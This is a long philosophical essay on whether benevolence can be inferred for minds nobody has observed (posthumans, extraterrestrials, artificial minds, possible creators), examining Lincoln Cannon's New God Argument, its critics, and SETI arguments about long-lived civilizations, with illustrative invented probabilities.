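# Whether benevolence can be inferred for a species or intelligence we have never observed

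## The question and the ways one might answer it

People in several fields ask how a mind that nobody has observed would treat beings weaker than itself. Philosophers of religion ask this about a creator, and astronomers ask it about whoever might send or receive a signal from another star. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities far beyond their present limits, ask it about the people or machines that may come after us. Some writers expect such minds to be kinder than we are. Their critics reply that no one has met one, and that human traits are a poor guide to the values of a nonhuman mind.

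Two religious writers had this argument in April 2010. Lincoln Cannon, an American software engineer and philosopher who had helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association four years earlier, had begun to present his New God Argument, most recently revised as *New God Argument Version 4.0* (Cannon, 2026). It concerns posthumans, descendants or successors of humanity whose capacities far exceed ours. Cannon (2010) wrote in *Trust in Posthumanity and the New God Argument* that they "probably are more benevolent than us". A pseudonymous Mormon blogger, Vblogger (2010), called the reasoning "tenuous at best" in *New God Argument Challenges*. She wrote that humanity has had the means to feed, shelter and vaccinate everyone for decades and has not done so, and that being kind does not bring people technical power. Cannon (2010) replied the same day, in *Perspective on the Benevolence Argument*,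 that a civilization gaining in power must become more benevolent "on the whole and among the empowered" or it will destroy itself, though he did not expect every individual to improve. He considered the logic valid and granted that the premises are controversial.

Astronomers were having a similar argument. Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) reported the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that "we only have to look at ourselves" to see how intelligent life might become something we would not want to meet. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (Wright and Oman-Reagan, 2017) quotes the opposite view from Jill Tarter, an astronomer who has spent her career on SETI, the search for signals from extraterrestrial intelligence. She thinks it makes no sense that a civilization could last far longer than ours and remain aggressive. The paper also quotes John Gertz, who opposes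 sending messages to other stars and says we know "absolutely nothing" about the intentions of extraterrestrials.

### Benevolence and its near neighbours

Benevolence is a standing disposition to promote the good of others for their own sake, including others who are weaker and cannot repay it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* distinguishes this trait from beneficence, which consists of acts. Benevolence depends on motive. The same encyclopedia's *Altruism* gives the example of a mother bear who risks her life for her cubs. She benefits them, but we need not suppose that she acts for their sake. The motive can be mixed. A driver who slows down near a playground because she cares about the children and fears prosecution still acts partly for the children's sake.

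One also has to specify who the "others" are. Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, asks whether Cannon's advanced beings would show compassion to one another, to animals or to artificial intelligences. Cannon (2025), in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, accepts that "compassion" merits a fuller definition. Who receives the compassion matters because several traits look like benevolence within a group but don't benefit outsiders.

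Cooperation means acting together for mutual gain, and it requires no concern for the other party. *About Altruism* (Lichtenberg, 2008) describes vampire bats that regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. Such an exchange works only where the animals meet repeatedly and can recognize each other. A civilization could cooperate in this way across many worlds and still have no reason to help a stranger that it expected to meet only once and that had nothing to give back.

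Members of a group can be peaceful toward one another without being peaceful toward outsiders. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) cites a remark by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that people keep sea lions in captivity partly because the animals can balance a ball on their noses. People might do this even if they lived in perfect harmony with one another.

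A species might also be merely non-aggressive. Baum and colleagues imagine extraterrestrials who are content on their own planet and have no wish to communicate. They would never attack us, but they also wouldn't help us during a plague. Moral philosophers call refraining from harm nonmaleficence, and most of them distinguish it from helping.

A civilization whose concern extends to everyone might still be dangerous to us. Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish civilizations, which value only their own lives and welfare, from universalist ones, which value the same things equally wherever they occur. A universalist civilization that wanted as many lives as possible might remove us if our resources could support more lives of another kind. Whether such a civilization is benevolent is debatable. It resembles a scholar who wants *Ulysses* to have readers because he loves the novel and cares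 nothing for the readers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not call such devotion altruism. But even a civilization that cared about each individual could decide against us when interests conflict, or be wrong about what is good for us. Evidence that a civilization is benevolent is therefore only partial evidence that it would do us good, and the reverse is also true.

### Four unobserved targets

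Much of the confusion in these debates comes from applying a conclusion about one kind of mind to another. The debates concern four kinds of mind, each connected to us in a different way.

Descendants of humanity have the closest link to us. Wójtowicz cites Cannon's own definition of posthumanity as the "evolutionary descendant of humanity". We know the ancestor well, and the descendants might inherit our temperament, institutions and books. But any technology able to make them posthuman would probably also let them change their temperament.

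An independently evolved species would share only physics and, presumably, some form of evolution by natural selection with us. Physics and chemistry very likely work the same way everywhere, but they determine little about a species' character. The scientist and novelist David Brin (2010), in *Perspectives on SETI and Aliens*, asks whether the descendants of pack carnivores, stalking predators or paranoid herd beasts would see altruism the way we, the descendants of gregarious apes, do.

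With artificial minds, the link is design and training. People choose the aims and the training material, at least for machines built on Earth, and researchers can experiment on existing systems. Nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task. According to an essay from Oxford University Press (2015), agents able to reprogram themselves might change their motives far more thoroughly than humans do. Expecting them to converge on values friendly to humans is, in the essay's phrase, "illicitly anthropocentric," meaning that it treats the human case as the standard for all minds.

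We know nothing independently about possible creators of our world, not even whether there are any. The only possible evidence is the world itself. Cannon's argument connects the creators to us by holding that they are posthumans, which implies, as Wójtowicz observes, that they came from some earlier humanity. This step is easy to miss but important, because if the creators did not descend from anything like us, what we learn about our own descendants has no bearing on them.

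None of the four need be a single character. Wright and Oman-Reagan use the term "monocultural fallacy" for treating an alien species as one civilization whose members always behave alike. Humanity would probably split over how to answer a signal, and the senders might be just as divided. Cannon shows some awareness of this in the qualification about "the empowered", since outsiders would deal mainly with whoever held power.

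### Four ways of reasoning to a mind nobody has met

The most familiar way is to generalize from observed cases. A traveller who finds every bakery she tries in a town closed on Mondays expects the next one to be closed too, but she should be less sure about bakeries abroad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about morality, in which someone concludes from her own acquaintances that all people are selfish, and others can fairly reply that her theory covers at most the people she knows. Hawking's remark is the same kind of generalization, from a sample of one technological species.

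An argument from analogy infers that one case has a feature because a similar case has it. A mechanic who has never opened a boat engine expects to find something like a car's fuel pump, and he is probably right, because both engines burn fuel. The similarity has to be relevant to the feature being inferred. Hawking compared alien visitors to Columbus, and optimists compare them to a humanity that has outgrown its wars. Wright and Oman-Reagan object to both comparisons because each relies on a popularized and partial version of human history.

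Reasoning from a mechanism requires no earlier case of the same kind. An engineer who knows how steel behaves can predict that a steel bridge she has never seen will lengthen in summer. Tarter and Cannon both use this kind of reasoning when they argue that great power without restraint leads to ruin, so whoever survives has restraint. The method can in principle apply to a species unlike any we know, which makes it the most promising of the four for distant targets. Anyone who uses it has to show that the mechanism operates in the target species and that it produces benevolence, rather than cooperation or a well-enforced truce, which might prevent ruin equally well.

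In the fourth form, we infer a cause from its effects, as when we see footprints in the snow and conclude that someone walked there. Baum and colleagues reason this way from the fact that we have detected no other civilizations. If civilizations could keep up exponential expansion across the galaxy, we would probably have detected one by now, so any civilization we do meet has more likely learned to live within its resources and has less need of ours. The weakness is that different causes can have the same effects. Baum and colleagues point out that people protect ecosystems either for their own benefit or for the ecosystems' sake, and a distant observer would see the same forest in both cases.

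### The vocabulary of probability

To generalize to an unobserved case, we must first choose a reference class, the set of cases we group it with to make a prediction. This choice can determine the answer. If we group an alien civilization with technological species, the only known example is humanity, whose record is mixed. If we group it with all living things, as Brin does at one point, altruism looks rare compared with predation and opportunism. A third possible class, civilizations that have lasted a million years, has no observed members.

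A selection effect is a distortion that arises when only some cases survive or can be observed. A researcher who asks eighty-year-old smokers whether smoking is dangerous will hear only from those who survived. SETI faces a similar problem. In *Extraterrestrial Altruism*, Vakoch (2014) asks whether the field's basic assumption that extraterrestrials will transmit for our benefit is only wishful thinking. Even a helpful message would be evidence about civilizations that send messages, and would reveal very little about those that keep quiet. Brin imagines a darker case, in which a wave of greedy exploitation once swept our part of the galaxy and happened to spare only Earth. Survivors here would see a calm sky, but they could not infer from it that their neighbours were gentle.

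The other three terms describe how a person should change her mind. The prior is the probability she gives a hypothesis before taking in a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' theorem connects them. Write B for "this civilization is benevolent" and E for the evidence:

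P(B given E) = P(E given B) × P(B) / [P(E given B) × P(B) + P(E given not-B) × P(not-B)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nearby civilization has left us alone. A benevolent one would do so 99 times in 100, and one without benevolence 90 times in 100, because most indifferent civilizations would not attack. Someone whose prior for benevolence was 50 per cent should move to about 52, and someone who began at 10 should move to about 11. Being left alone is very weak evidence, and the two people remain about as far apart as before. Now suppose that the civilization sends a cure for a disease, at some sacrifice to itself and with no hope of return, and that a benevolent civilization would do this 30 times in 100 and any other kind once in 100. The same two people should move from 50 and 10 per cent to about 97 and 77.

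We have, at best, the first sort of evidence and none of the second. This partly explains a pattern Wright and Oman-Reagan see in the dispute over sending messages to other stars, where people's attitudes generally reflect their priors about whether being noticed by an alien intelligence would harm or benefit us. Brin says more bluntly that when a field has no data, bright people see their own dreams and biases in it.

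### Two strengths of the objection

The objection "How could anyone know?" has a weak form, that the evidence we have does not support a verdict, and a strong form, that no evidence ever could. Vblogger and Wójtowicz mostly make the weak objection. Wójtowicz calls the step from greater destructive capacity to greater compassion "not obvious" and finds Cannon's reasons for it sparse. The Oxford University Press essay comes close to the strong objection when it denies that we can attribute our values to superintelligences or to any God they might discover. Some philosophers hold a similar view about a creator's purposes.

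The difference between the strong and weak forms can be stated exactly in terms of likelihoods. The strong form requires that every possible observation be just as probable from a benevolent mind as from any other, so that the posterior always equals the prior. That is a very large claim, because it implies that neither the costly cure nor an invasion would be evidence about benevolence. The weak form requires only that what we have observed so far resembles the case of the quiet neighbour, or that nobody can estimate the likelihoods well enough to use them.

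An answer to one form can leave the other unanswered. Before 1959, nobody had seen the far side of the Moon. It was sensible to decline to describe it but wrong to call it unknowable, and proving that it was knowable would not have shown what was there. Similarly, a philosopher who shows that a gift requiring sacrifice would be good evidence of benevolence answers the strong form, but the weak form remains because no such gift has arrived. Conversely, a historian's record of human moral progress might satisfy a doubter who wanted more data, but not one who denies that human data bear on non-human minds. Baum and colleagues take a middle position that seems about right for extraterrestrials: we do not know, and cannot know for sure before contact, but we have enough information for educated guesses. The strong form is least plausible for artificial minds, because their builders can at least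 test earlier systems. It is most plausible for creators, because no one can arrange a test or compare our world with another.

Neither form gives any reason to expect malice. The SETI Institute's *Are aliens hostile?* reports Hawking's worry that we do not know who is out there and that they might not be well-intentioned. That cautious wording is fair, but malice, a desire to harm others for its own sake, is as specific a hypothesis as benevolence and needs its own evidence. Most of the possibilities between the two involve indifference or ordinary self-interest. Vblogger oversteps when she says that a naturally evolved posthuman seems more likely to be a Hitler than a Gandhi, because she is forecasting from human behaviour, which a thorough sceptic would not allow. Ignorance does not justify even odds either, because the odds depend on how the possibilities are divided. With equal shares,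 benevolence gets one half if the options are "benevolent" and "not benevolent", but one third if they are "benevolent", "indifferent" and "malicious", even though the evidence is the same.

Counting imagined outcomes can't establish whether an unobserved intelligence is likely to be benevolent. Baum and colleagues list more harmful scenarios than beneficial ones, but warn that the number of scenarios doesn't indicate how likely harm is. Caution can still be reasonable, since a small chance of losing everything may outweigh a large chance of a pleasant exchange, but that is a judgement about the stakes, not about how likely harm is. Brin, for example, opposes sending messages to the stars even though he thinks a message is unlikely to bring an invasion.

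## The New God Argument's case for compassionate posthumans

Lincoln Cannon sets out his case for compassionate posthumans in numbered premises, so readers can check each step. He has revised it over eighteen years, and the revisions show which steps gave him trouble.

### What Cannon and West set out to show

Cannon, who has degrees in philosophy and business, was president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association from its founding in 2006 until 2016. He worked out the argument in 2008 with Joseph West, who later co-wrote the book chapter where it first appeared in print. Cannon (2019) recalls in *Evolution of the New God Argument* that Chris Bradford helped them finish it the evening before the Sunstone Symposium in Salt Lake City, where they presented it to about fifty people.

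The Mormon setting explains much of the argument's structure. In most Christian theology, God has no beginning and made the world out of nothing. Joseph Smith, who founded Mormonism, taught that God was once as we are now and advanced to godhood, and that people can learn to do the same. This God organizes worlds under laws that already exist. With enough technology, a descendant of some earlier humanity would come fairly close to that description.

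*The New God Argument Begins* (Cannon, 2008) is the transcript of a presentation that its three speakers gave with atheists in mind. They wanted to show people who expect humanity to acquire godlike powers that their own assumptions lead to trust in beings who might qualify as gods, but they did not claim to compel anyone to believe. They started from what they called the Faith Position, that our civilization probably will not go extinct before it becomes an advanced one, and told the audience that they shared no basis for going further with anyone unwilling to grant this.

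### From charity to compassion

Cannon has changed the argument's benevolence section more than any other part. In 2008 it consisted of three "Charity Arguments". The presenters thought the argument from angels was the weakest. According to that argument, advanced civilizations have at least minimal benevolence because none has stopped our progress.

The Charity Argument from Creation concerns civilizations that make worlds. Such a civilization would suspect that someone had made its own world too, so it might treat its creatures as it hoped its creator would treat it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that fear of punishment could produce this behaviour, but the presenter at Sunstone found parental love a more persuasive motive. A creator who behaves well only in case someone is watching is prudent rather than benevolent, and would stop behaving well once it stopped being afraid.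 Love for its creatures would be benevolence, but the only evidence offered for it comes from human families.

The later arguments all developed from the third, the Charity Argument from Faith. Its premise is that weapons improve faster than defences. The presenters asked their audience to imagine a weapon that could destroy the planet and cost a few dollars. If people were no kinder than they are now and no better defended, someone would use it. So a civilization that survives such a period must have become more benevolent. The presenters said greater benevolence was necessary for survival but not sufficient, since an asteroid could still destroy a benevolent civilization.

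In March 2010 Cannon kept only this one and renamed it the Benevolence Argument. The others still had merit, according to Cannon (2010), in *New God Argument Version 2.0*, but this one lent itself best to formal statement. It had two premises besides the Faith Position:

- Either posthumans' power to destroy has probably not grown faster than their power to defend, or posthumans are probably more benevolent than us, or we will probably go extinct before becoming posthumans.
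- Posthumans' power to destroy probably has grown faster than their power to defend.

Cannon's talk the same day, *Theological Implications of the New God Argument* (2010), supported the second premise with the history of weapons. The intervals between the spear, the bow, gunpowder and the nuclear bomb grew shorter, while shields, armour, city walls and finally oceans stopped protecting people. This is reasonable evidence about humans. His support for the first premise, that benevolence explains why we are still here, is much weaker. Fear of retaliation or luck could also explain decades without nuclear war. Cannon allowed that self-interest encourages benevolence, but he did not try to separate the two.

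Four years later, Cannon took a different approach in *New God Argument Version 3.0* (2014), a version he called experimental. He renamed this part the Compassion Argument and proposed that posthumans would become compassionate by "connecting experientially" with the creatures they made. He concluded that they are probably more compassionate toward us than we can imagine. But his opening assumption already included the claim that posthumans will cultivate compassion in this way, so he had assumed most of his conclusion.

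Cannon (2015), in *New God Argument Version 3.1*, went back to the older form for a paper in the journal *Theology and Science*. Two months later, in *New God Argument (Version 3.2)*, Cannon (2015) added the word "decentralized" to the premise about destructive capacity. He recognized that a civilization might concentrate its destructive power so heavily that it would not need more cooperation or compassion, though he thought this unlikely. The the change is still a large concession, because it limits the survival argument to civilizations in which many parties can do great harm. If one ruler controls every dangerous weapon, the ruler's subjects can't destroy the civilization however much they hate one another, and the ruler needs only enough sense not to destroy it himself.

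*New God Argument (Version 3.3)* (Cannon, 2016) simplifies the premises and adjusts the definitions to match. It defines compassion as the "capacity to refrain from thwarting or to assist with achieving goals". This requires much less than benevolence. A rich miser has the capacity to assist his neighbours, and a man who has never thought about his neighbours refrains from thwarting them, but neither man cares about them. Version 3.4, which Cannon presented in 2019, replaced destructive capacity with power in general.

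### Version 4.0, premise by premise

Cannon published version 4.0 in July 2026. The part about compassion has three assumptions, which he gives in this order:

1. **Courage.** We, as a human civilization, probably will not become extinct before evolving into a superhuman one.
2. **Alignment.** Either we probably will become extinct first, or we, as a superhuman civilization, probably will centralize power, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.
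3. **Decentralization.** We, as a superhuman civilization, probably will decentralize power.

Cannon later used "superhuman" in place of "posthuman." He calls the middle alternative in the second premise the Singleton Hypothesis. A singleton is a single decision-making power at the highest level of a civilization, with no effective rival.

The deduction works by elimination. Of the three possibilities, Courage rules out extinction and Decentralization rules out the singleton, which leaves compassion.

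The argument proceeds by elimination, so it is only as strong as its list of possible outcomes, which the Alignment assumption supplies. Cannon's reason for expecting a civilization that avoids both extinction and a singleton to be compassionate is that decentralized power on a superhuman scale would cultivate and depend on cooperation "at extents practically indistinguishable from compassion". Whether decentralizing power has that effect is a separate question. Even if it does, members of a civilization could cooperate with each other without caring about outsiders such as us.

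The premise also changes subject partway through. The first two alternatives concern what *we* will do, while the third concerns superhuman civilizations generally. In 2010 Cannon connected them by "assuming we're not unique". That assumption is modest if the other civilizations descend from something like humanity, but much bigger if they evolved separately.

The Creation Argument has the same form. It extends Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if civilizations like ours come to run many simulated histories, we are probably living in one. According to Cannon, either we will probably go extinct first, or we will probably not create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world. If the first two are false, the third follows because created histories would vastly outnumber the rest. Cannon combines this conclusion with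 the one about compassion and calls the result the God Conclusion.

### How probable is "probably"?

Marek Wójtowicz, a philosopher at the University of Silesia in Katowice, translated an earlier version of the argument into logical notation. He worked from the text in Cannon's 2022 book, where the premise still concerned decentralized destructive capacity. He found the inference correct only if "probably" means a probability above 50 per cent. He cites a survey in which people assigned the word probabilities from 45 to 85 per cent, mostly between 75 and 80. If 45 per cent counts as probable, then an event at 45 per cent and its opposite at 55 are both probable, so accepting one does not rule out the other and the elimination fails.

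Cannon accepted the condition in his reply and called it "true, important, but not problematic". He also pointed out that his either-or premises allow more than one alternative to be true. Both answers are correct. Wójtowicz had said that the second point made no difference to the result.

The objections to the content are harder to answer. Wójtowicz observes that once we assume survival, the case for compassion rests on a single step, from "they will have more decentralized destructive capacity" to "they will be more compassionate". He thinks the first claim is realistic, given the history of weapons, but finds Cannon's support for the step "hardly convincing". He also asks who would receive the compassion and whether anyone would need it. The dictionary defines compassion as sympathy for suffering or bad luck and a wish to help, and Wójtowicz wonders what use it would have among posthumans,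 who no longer suffer in the usual transhumanist picture.

Cannon conceded in his reply that the step needs more explanation. He has in mind a fuller definition of compassion that would emphasize observable behaviour over "inaccessible emotions". This would make the claim easier to test but move it further from benevolence, which depends on motive. Even with this definition, we could not infer how posthumans treat the weak from their good behaviour among equals. Version 4.0, which appeared a year later, still does not specify who receives the compassion.

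Wójtowicz argued that superhumanity cannot both come from humanity and have created it. Cannon rightly answered that this is not a contradiction, since a person can be both a descendant and an ancestor, and one superhuman civilization could exist before us and another after us.

A further difficulty remains even when "probably" means more than 50 per cent. In the version that Wójtowicz examined, Cannon assumed outright that humanity will survive. In version 4.0 he assumes only that it *probably* will. He says that his changes of wording leave the intended meaning as it was, but this one forces a choice between two readings of the conclusion. Take some invented figures, and suppose for the moment that the three outcomes cover every possibility:

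| Outcome | Share of all futures | Share of futures in which we become superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction first | 40% | none |
| Superhuman, with centralized power | 24% | 40% |
| Superhuman, with decentralized power and compassion | 36% | 60% |

One of the three outcomes must happen, but none has a probability as high as 50 per cent. If "probably" refers to all futures, every alternative in the Alignment assumption is therefore false, and so is the assumption. Similarly, one horse must win a three-horse race, but it doesn't follow that any one of them will probably win. Alignment is attractive because it seems that we will surely die out, fall under one power or grow kinder, but that doesn't support the claim that one of these is *probable*.

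The argument works better if the second and third alternatives refer only to futures in which we become superhuman. Courage is true, because we survive in 60 per cent of futures. Decentralization is true, because power is decentralized in 36 of those 60, which is again 60 per cent. Compassion has the same 60 per cent, so Alignment is true and the conclusion follows. Cannon needs this conditional reading, and it fits his wording that superhuman civilizations *would be* more compassionate. It lets him say that a surviving humanity would probably be kinder, but not that a kinder humanity probably lies ahead, because on these figures the chance of that is 36 per cent.

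The figures also favour the argument, since they count every civilization with decentralized power as compassionate. If a quarter of those civilizations keep the peace through threats and treaties and are no kinder than we are, and no singleton is compassionate either, then only 27 of the 60 surviving futures, or 45 per cent, are compassionate. Courage and Decentralization are still true, but the conclusion is false even on the conditional reading. The assumption that fails is Alignment, which Wójtowicz found the least supported in its earlier form.

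The conditional reading suits possible creators in one respect, because anyone who created our world must have survived long enough to do it. But the 60 per cent came from a guess about our own future, and the God Conclusion also needs a second figure. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a superhuman civilization created our world, and a 60 per cent chance that any such civilization is more compassionate than we are, then both halves of the God Conclusion are true as Cannon words them. But the chance that a *compassionate* superhuman civilization created our world is 60 per cent of 60 per cent, or 36 per cent. In version 3.3 Cannon defined God as a superhumanity that is both more compassionate than we are and our creator. On these figures, such a God probably does not exist.

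### The exchange of April 2010

Vblogger had attacked the weak step fifteen years before Wójtowicz, without any notation. *New God Argument Challenges* cites the world's neglect of its poor, and also argues that nothing in Cannon's reasoning would separate people with good motives from people with evil ones. She therefore expected the struggle between them to continue among posthumans much as it does among us. She believed God would separate them at a final judgement. Bradford asked in a comment why she expected God to keep power from Hitler later, when God had not stopped him on Earth. She answered that she had meant the life to come.

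Cannon answers part of her complaint by saying that benevolence has to grow only on the whole and among the powerful. His mechanism removes whole civilizations, not individuals, when their powerful members are too reckless or cruel for the weapons they hold. A civilization of Hitlers with planet-destroying weapons might well destroy itself. But because the mechanism works through self-destruction, it can't remove a careful tyrant. As evidence that people have become more benevolent than their ancestors, Cannon pointed to a talk by Steven Pinker on the decline of violence.

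Vblogger returned to the subject the same day, citing Hawking's warning, reported in Scientific American's *Alien horror*, that extraterrestrials might come looking for resources as Europeans did in the New World. Cannon replied under her post, and again the next day. Cannon (2010) wrote in *Should we talk to aliens?* that a fleet able to cross an ocean faces "a far lower natural benevolence barrier" than visitors who can cross galaxies. He meant that technology powerful enough to cross galaxies would have destroyed its owners unless they were kinder than the owners of the fleet. In *Questioning Assumption of Benevolence*, Vblogger (2010) agreed that Hawking was speculating but said that Cannon was too.

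She was right about that. The benevolence barrier restates the first premise of the Benevolence Argument, as Cannon acknowledged when he called it an assumption of his argument. Someone who doubts the premise has no reason to accept the barrier without independent evidence that dangerous technology weeds out the unkind, and neither of them had any.

Cannon (2013) later conceded more in *Evil Gods will rise and fall they must*, calling the Benevolence Argument "a probabilistic generalization" and allowing that evil superintelligence may still arise from time to time, or even persist. He finds the same picture in Mormon scripture, where good keeps a general advantage over evil but never eliminates it. This position is more believable than the one Vblogger attacked, but it is less reassuring to anyone who expects to deal with one particular posthuman power, which could be evil even if posthumans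 are generally benevolent.

### What practical trust can justify

At the end of his reply to Vblogger, Cannon set the evidence aside. He wrote that he did not know whether people would learn benevolence by themselves or God would impose it. But he thought someone who believes the work is ours is more likely to help than someone who expects God to do it all. "That's what I choose to believe", he wrote of the view that the work is ours, because he thought it could make a difference.

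This kind of reasoning has been part of the argument from the beginning. The presenters in 2008 imagined an asteroid due to strike the Earth in five years. They thought most people, however anxious, would start building something to deflect it. They also said that a pile of materials at a dock may become a ship if somebody trusts that it can and gets to work. In 2010 Cannon gave the example of a man who wants a chair, finds none and makes one. On this view, some truths depend on what people intend. On his index page, *New God Argument*, he calls the whole an argument for "warranted trust" and denies that it is a proof.

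Practical reasons of this sort justify effort. The people building the asteroid deflector do not need to think they will probably succeed, because a 5 per cent chance would be plenty if the alternative were certain death. Practical reasons can also justify hope, in the sense of keeping a good outcome in mind and planning for it. Hope can even make the outcome more likely when the outcome depends on the person who hopes. A belief that humanity can become kinder may help to make it kinder, and the same could be true of artificial minds, whose makers decide how to build and train them.

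They can't justify a prediction, and Cannon sometimes uses them for one. For example, suppose a search party is looking for a hiker who went missing in dry country a week ago. The searchers act as though he is alive, because the search matters only if he is. He could have survived only by finding water, so they check the creek beds first. Both decisions make sense even if he is probably dead. But neither gives the searchers any evidence that the creeks hold water, so they should carry their own. In the same way, we can act as though humanity will survive, recognize that it may need to become kinder to survive, and work toward that. Doing so gives us no information about whether kind posthumans will exist, let alone whether they already do.

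The 2008 presentation contains a clear case of the slip. Bostrom had written that he hoped probes would find no life on Mars, because if life begins easily and yet we see no advanced civilizations, something may usually destroy species like ours before they advance that far. Cannon accepted that a discovery of simple life would leave two main possibilities, that we will probably go extinct or that advanced civilizations are common and we have failed to notice them. He then held that our "moral responsibility" is to reaffirm that we will survive and so to trust that advanced civilizations are probable. We may have a moral duty not to give up on our own future, but that duty has no bearing on how many civilizations there are around other stars.

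Cannon replies that many transhumanists actually believe humanity will become superhuman, rather than just acting as though it will. If they also believe that survival without a singleton requires compassion, and that power will stay decentralized, they should believe the conclusion too, because it follows from those beliefs. This is fair, and it is probably the most the argument can do. But a transhumanist who finds kind superhuman civilizations implausible can reject a premise instead. She may decide that extinction is more likely than she had thought, that power will end up in one place, or that a civilization can last without compassion. To choose which belief to give up, she would need evidence about those three matters, which Cannon's premises don't provide.

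Cannon distinguished trusting in a benevolent posthuman future from predicting one. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (October 2010), he responded to a talk in which Joshua Fox argued that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. Cannon agreed completely with Fox that people should engineer benevolence into such systems and not assume that it will emerge, but he was "still divided" on whether a civilization could become posthuman without growing kinder. Either way, he wrote, we should put our "practical working trust" in the *possibility* of a benevolent posthuman future. Someone can do that while thinking such a future unlikely.

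## Whether long survival selects for benevolence

In October 2010 Cannon was still undecided about whether a civilization could gain posthuman power without growing kinder. Some astronomers had argued for decades that no civilization could keep such power for long unless its members were peaceful. Their argument has four steps:

1. A civilization that keeps improving its technology eventually gains the power to destroy itself.
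2. If its members are prone to attack one another, they sooner or later use that power, and the civilization ends.
3. The civilizations that last are therefore mostly peaceful.
4. Any civilization we meet has probably lasted a long time, so it is probably peaceful too.

The fourth step is the least doubtful. A society slightly behind ours would have no radio telescopes and could not signal us, so whoever sends a signal is probably ahead of us, and nothing suggests that the gap would be small. When the SETI researcher Allen Tough searched the literature in the 1980s, he found nobody who claimed that many civilizations in the galaxy were less than 10,000 years ahead of us. In a 2000 survey of the likely effects of contact, the psychologist Albert Harrison and the historian of astronomy Steven Dick cited an estimate that the average civilization may be two billion years older than ours. The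 second and third steps need more support, and benevolence does not appear in any of the four.

### Sagan's technological adolescence

The American astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period "technological adolescence". In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, he pointed out that a single message from space would show, even before anyone decoded it, that a civilization can live through this period, since its senders would have done so. This inference is sound but modest, because the message would not show how they survived. In the same way, a climber's return from a summit shows that people can survive the climb, but not whether she was careful, well equipped or lucky.

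In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) wrote that some civilizations place limits on what people may do and pass safely through the "time of perils", while others are "not so lucky or so prudent" and perish. Neither luck nor prudence implies kindness. A government that forbids private citizens to own plutonium is prudent whether or not it cares about them.

According to Brin, in *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, Sagan held that species which did not overcome their aggression would destroy themselves. Brin noticed that if most civilizations died young, that would also help explain why nobody had heard from any, even though Sagan and his colleagues had guessed that our galaxy contains about a million technical civilizations. He found it ironic that SETI's optimists had to suppose that so many civilizations had died. A danger severe enough to make the survivors reliably peaceful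 would also leave few of them for us to meet.

Harrison and Dick call this way of thinking reverse engineering. We infer what the senders must be like from our ability to detect them, as we might infer something about a car's engine from its acceleration and top speed. They prefer this to projecting our wishes and fears onto the senders, but say that it yields only an educated guess. The guess depends heavily on what the guesser believes makes a society last. They mention that someone could use the same reasoning to conclude that old civilizations have no competing monotheistic religions, because religious wars destroy societies. Brin recalls that Soviet doctrine expected every advanced civilization to be altruistic and socialist, and that Russian and European researchers later stopped expecting socialism but still expected altruism.

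### Harrison's two accounts of how societies grow old

In 2000 and again in 2014, Harrison compared two accounts of what makes societies last. On the "paranoid" account, authoritarian and self-serving societies that rely on threats, bluff and force outlive the others. On the "pronoid" account, the long-lived societies are democratic, inclusive and reluctant to use force. He thought the record on Earth fits the pronoid account better, because societies have come to treat ever larger groups of people as insiders and authoritarian governments have been giving way to liberal democracies. He wrote that democracies do not go to war with one another and that they form effective defensive pacts. He also cited the decline of violence.

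The evidence about alliances is the most useful, because alliances can defeat aggressors long before anyone has a weapon that can destroy a planet. A belligerent state makes enemies who may combine against it, while a state that keeps its promises gets help when attacked. But members of a defensive pact help each other because they expect help in return, so they have no reason to include a people with nothing to offer. Several democracies belonged to such alliances while ruling colonies by force.

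Harrison's evidence also concerns states, while the survival argument concerns whole civilizations. When an aggressive state collapses, its neighbours carry on, and historians can compare it with them. We cannot compare civilizations this way, because we know of only one and it has not ended. Harrison and Dick take the end of the Cold War as a sign that societies may survive their technological adolescence. That is encouraging, but fear of retaliation explains the outcome at least as well as goodwill does.

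### The argument in invented numbers

Suppose that when civilizations first gain the power to destroy themselves, 20 per cent are peaceable, meaning that their members do not attack one another. Half of these last a long time. The other 80 per cent are aggressive, and only 5 per cent of those last. Out of 100 civilizations, 10 peaceable and 4 aggressive ones survive, so 71 per cent of the survivors are peaceable. The figures are invented, but they show that the reasoning in the third step is valid. The peaceable share rises because most of the aggressive civilizations are gone, and no civilization has to improve for this to happen.

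The result depends on what share of civilizations were peaceable at the start, which nobody knows. In this example, a peaceable civilization is ten times as likely to survive as an aggressive one, so survival multiplies the odds that a civilization is peaceable by ten. If only 2 per cent had been peaceable at the start, 17 per cent of those that survived the same danger would have been peaceable. There is only one humanity, so for our own descendants the 71 per cent would be the probability that humanity is peaceable if it lasts, rather than a share of survivors.

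Suppose instead that coercion holds another 20 per cent of civilizations together, and that half of these survive too. The remaining 60 per cent are aggressive and still have a 5 per cent chance of survival. Out of 100 civilizations, 10 peaceable, 10 coerced and 3 aggressive ones survive, so the peaceable share of survivors falls to 43 per cent. It falls because coercion is another way to survive, even though peaceable civilizations are as common and as likely to survive as before.

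Finally, suppose that only a quarter of the peaceable civilizations care about outsiders, and that none of the others do. Then 2.5 of every 23 survivors, or 11 per cent, are benevolent toward us.

| Invented case | Peaceable share | Share benevolent toward outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| All civilizations, before any destroy themselves | 20% | 5% |
| Survivors, if there is no coercion | 71% | 18% |
| Survivors, if coercion holds a fifth of civilizations together | 43% | 11% |
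| The same, if aggressive civilizations survive 25% of the time | 29% | 7% |

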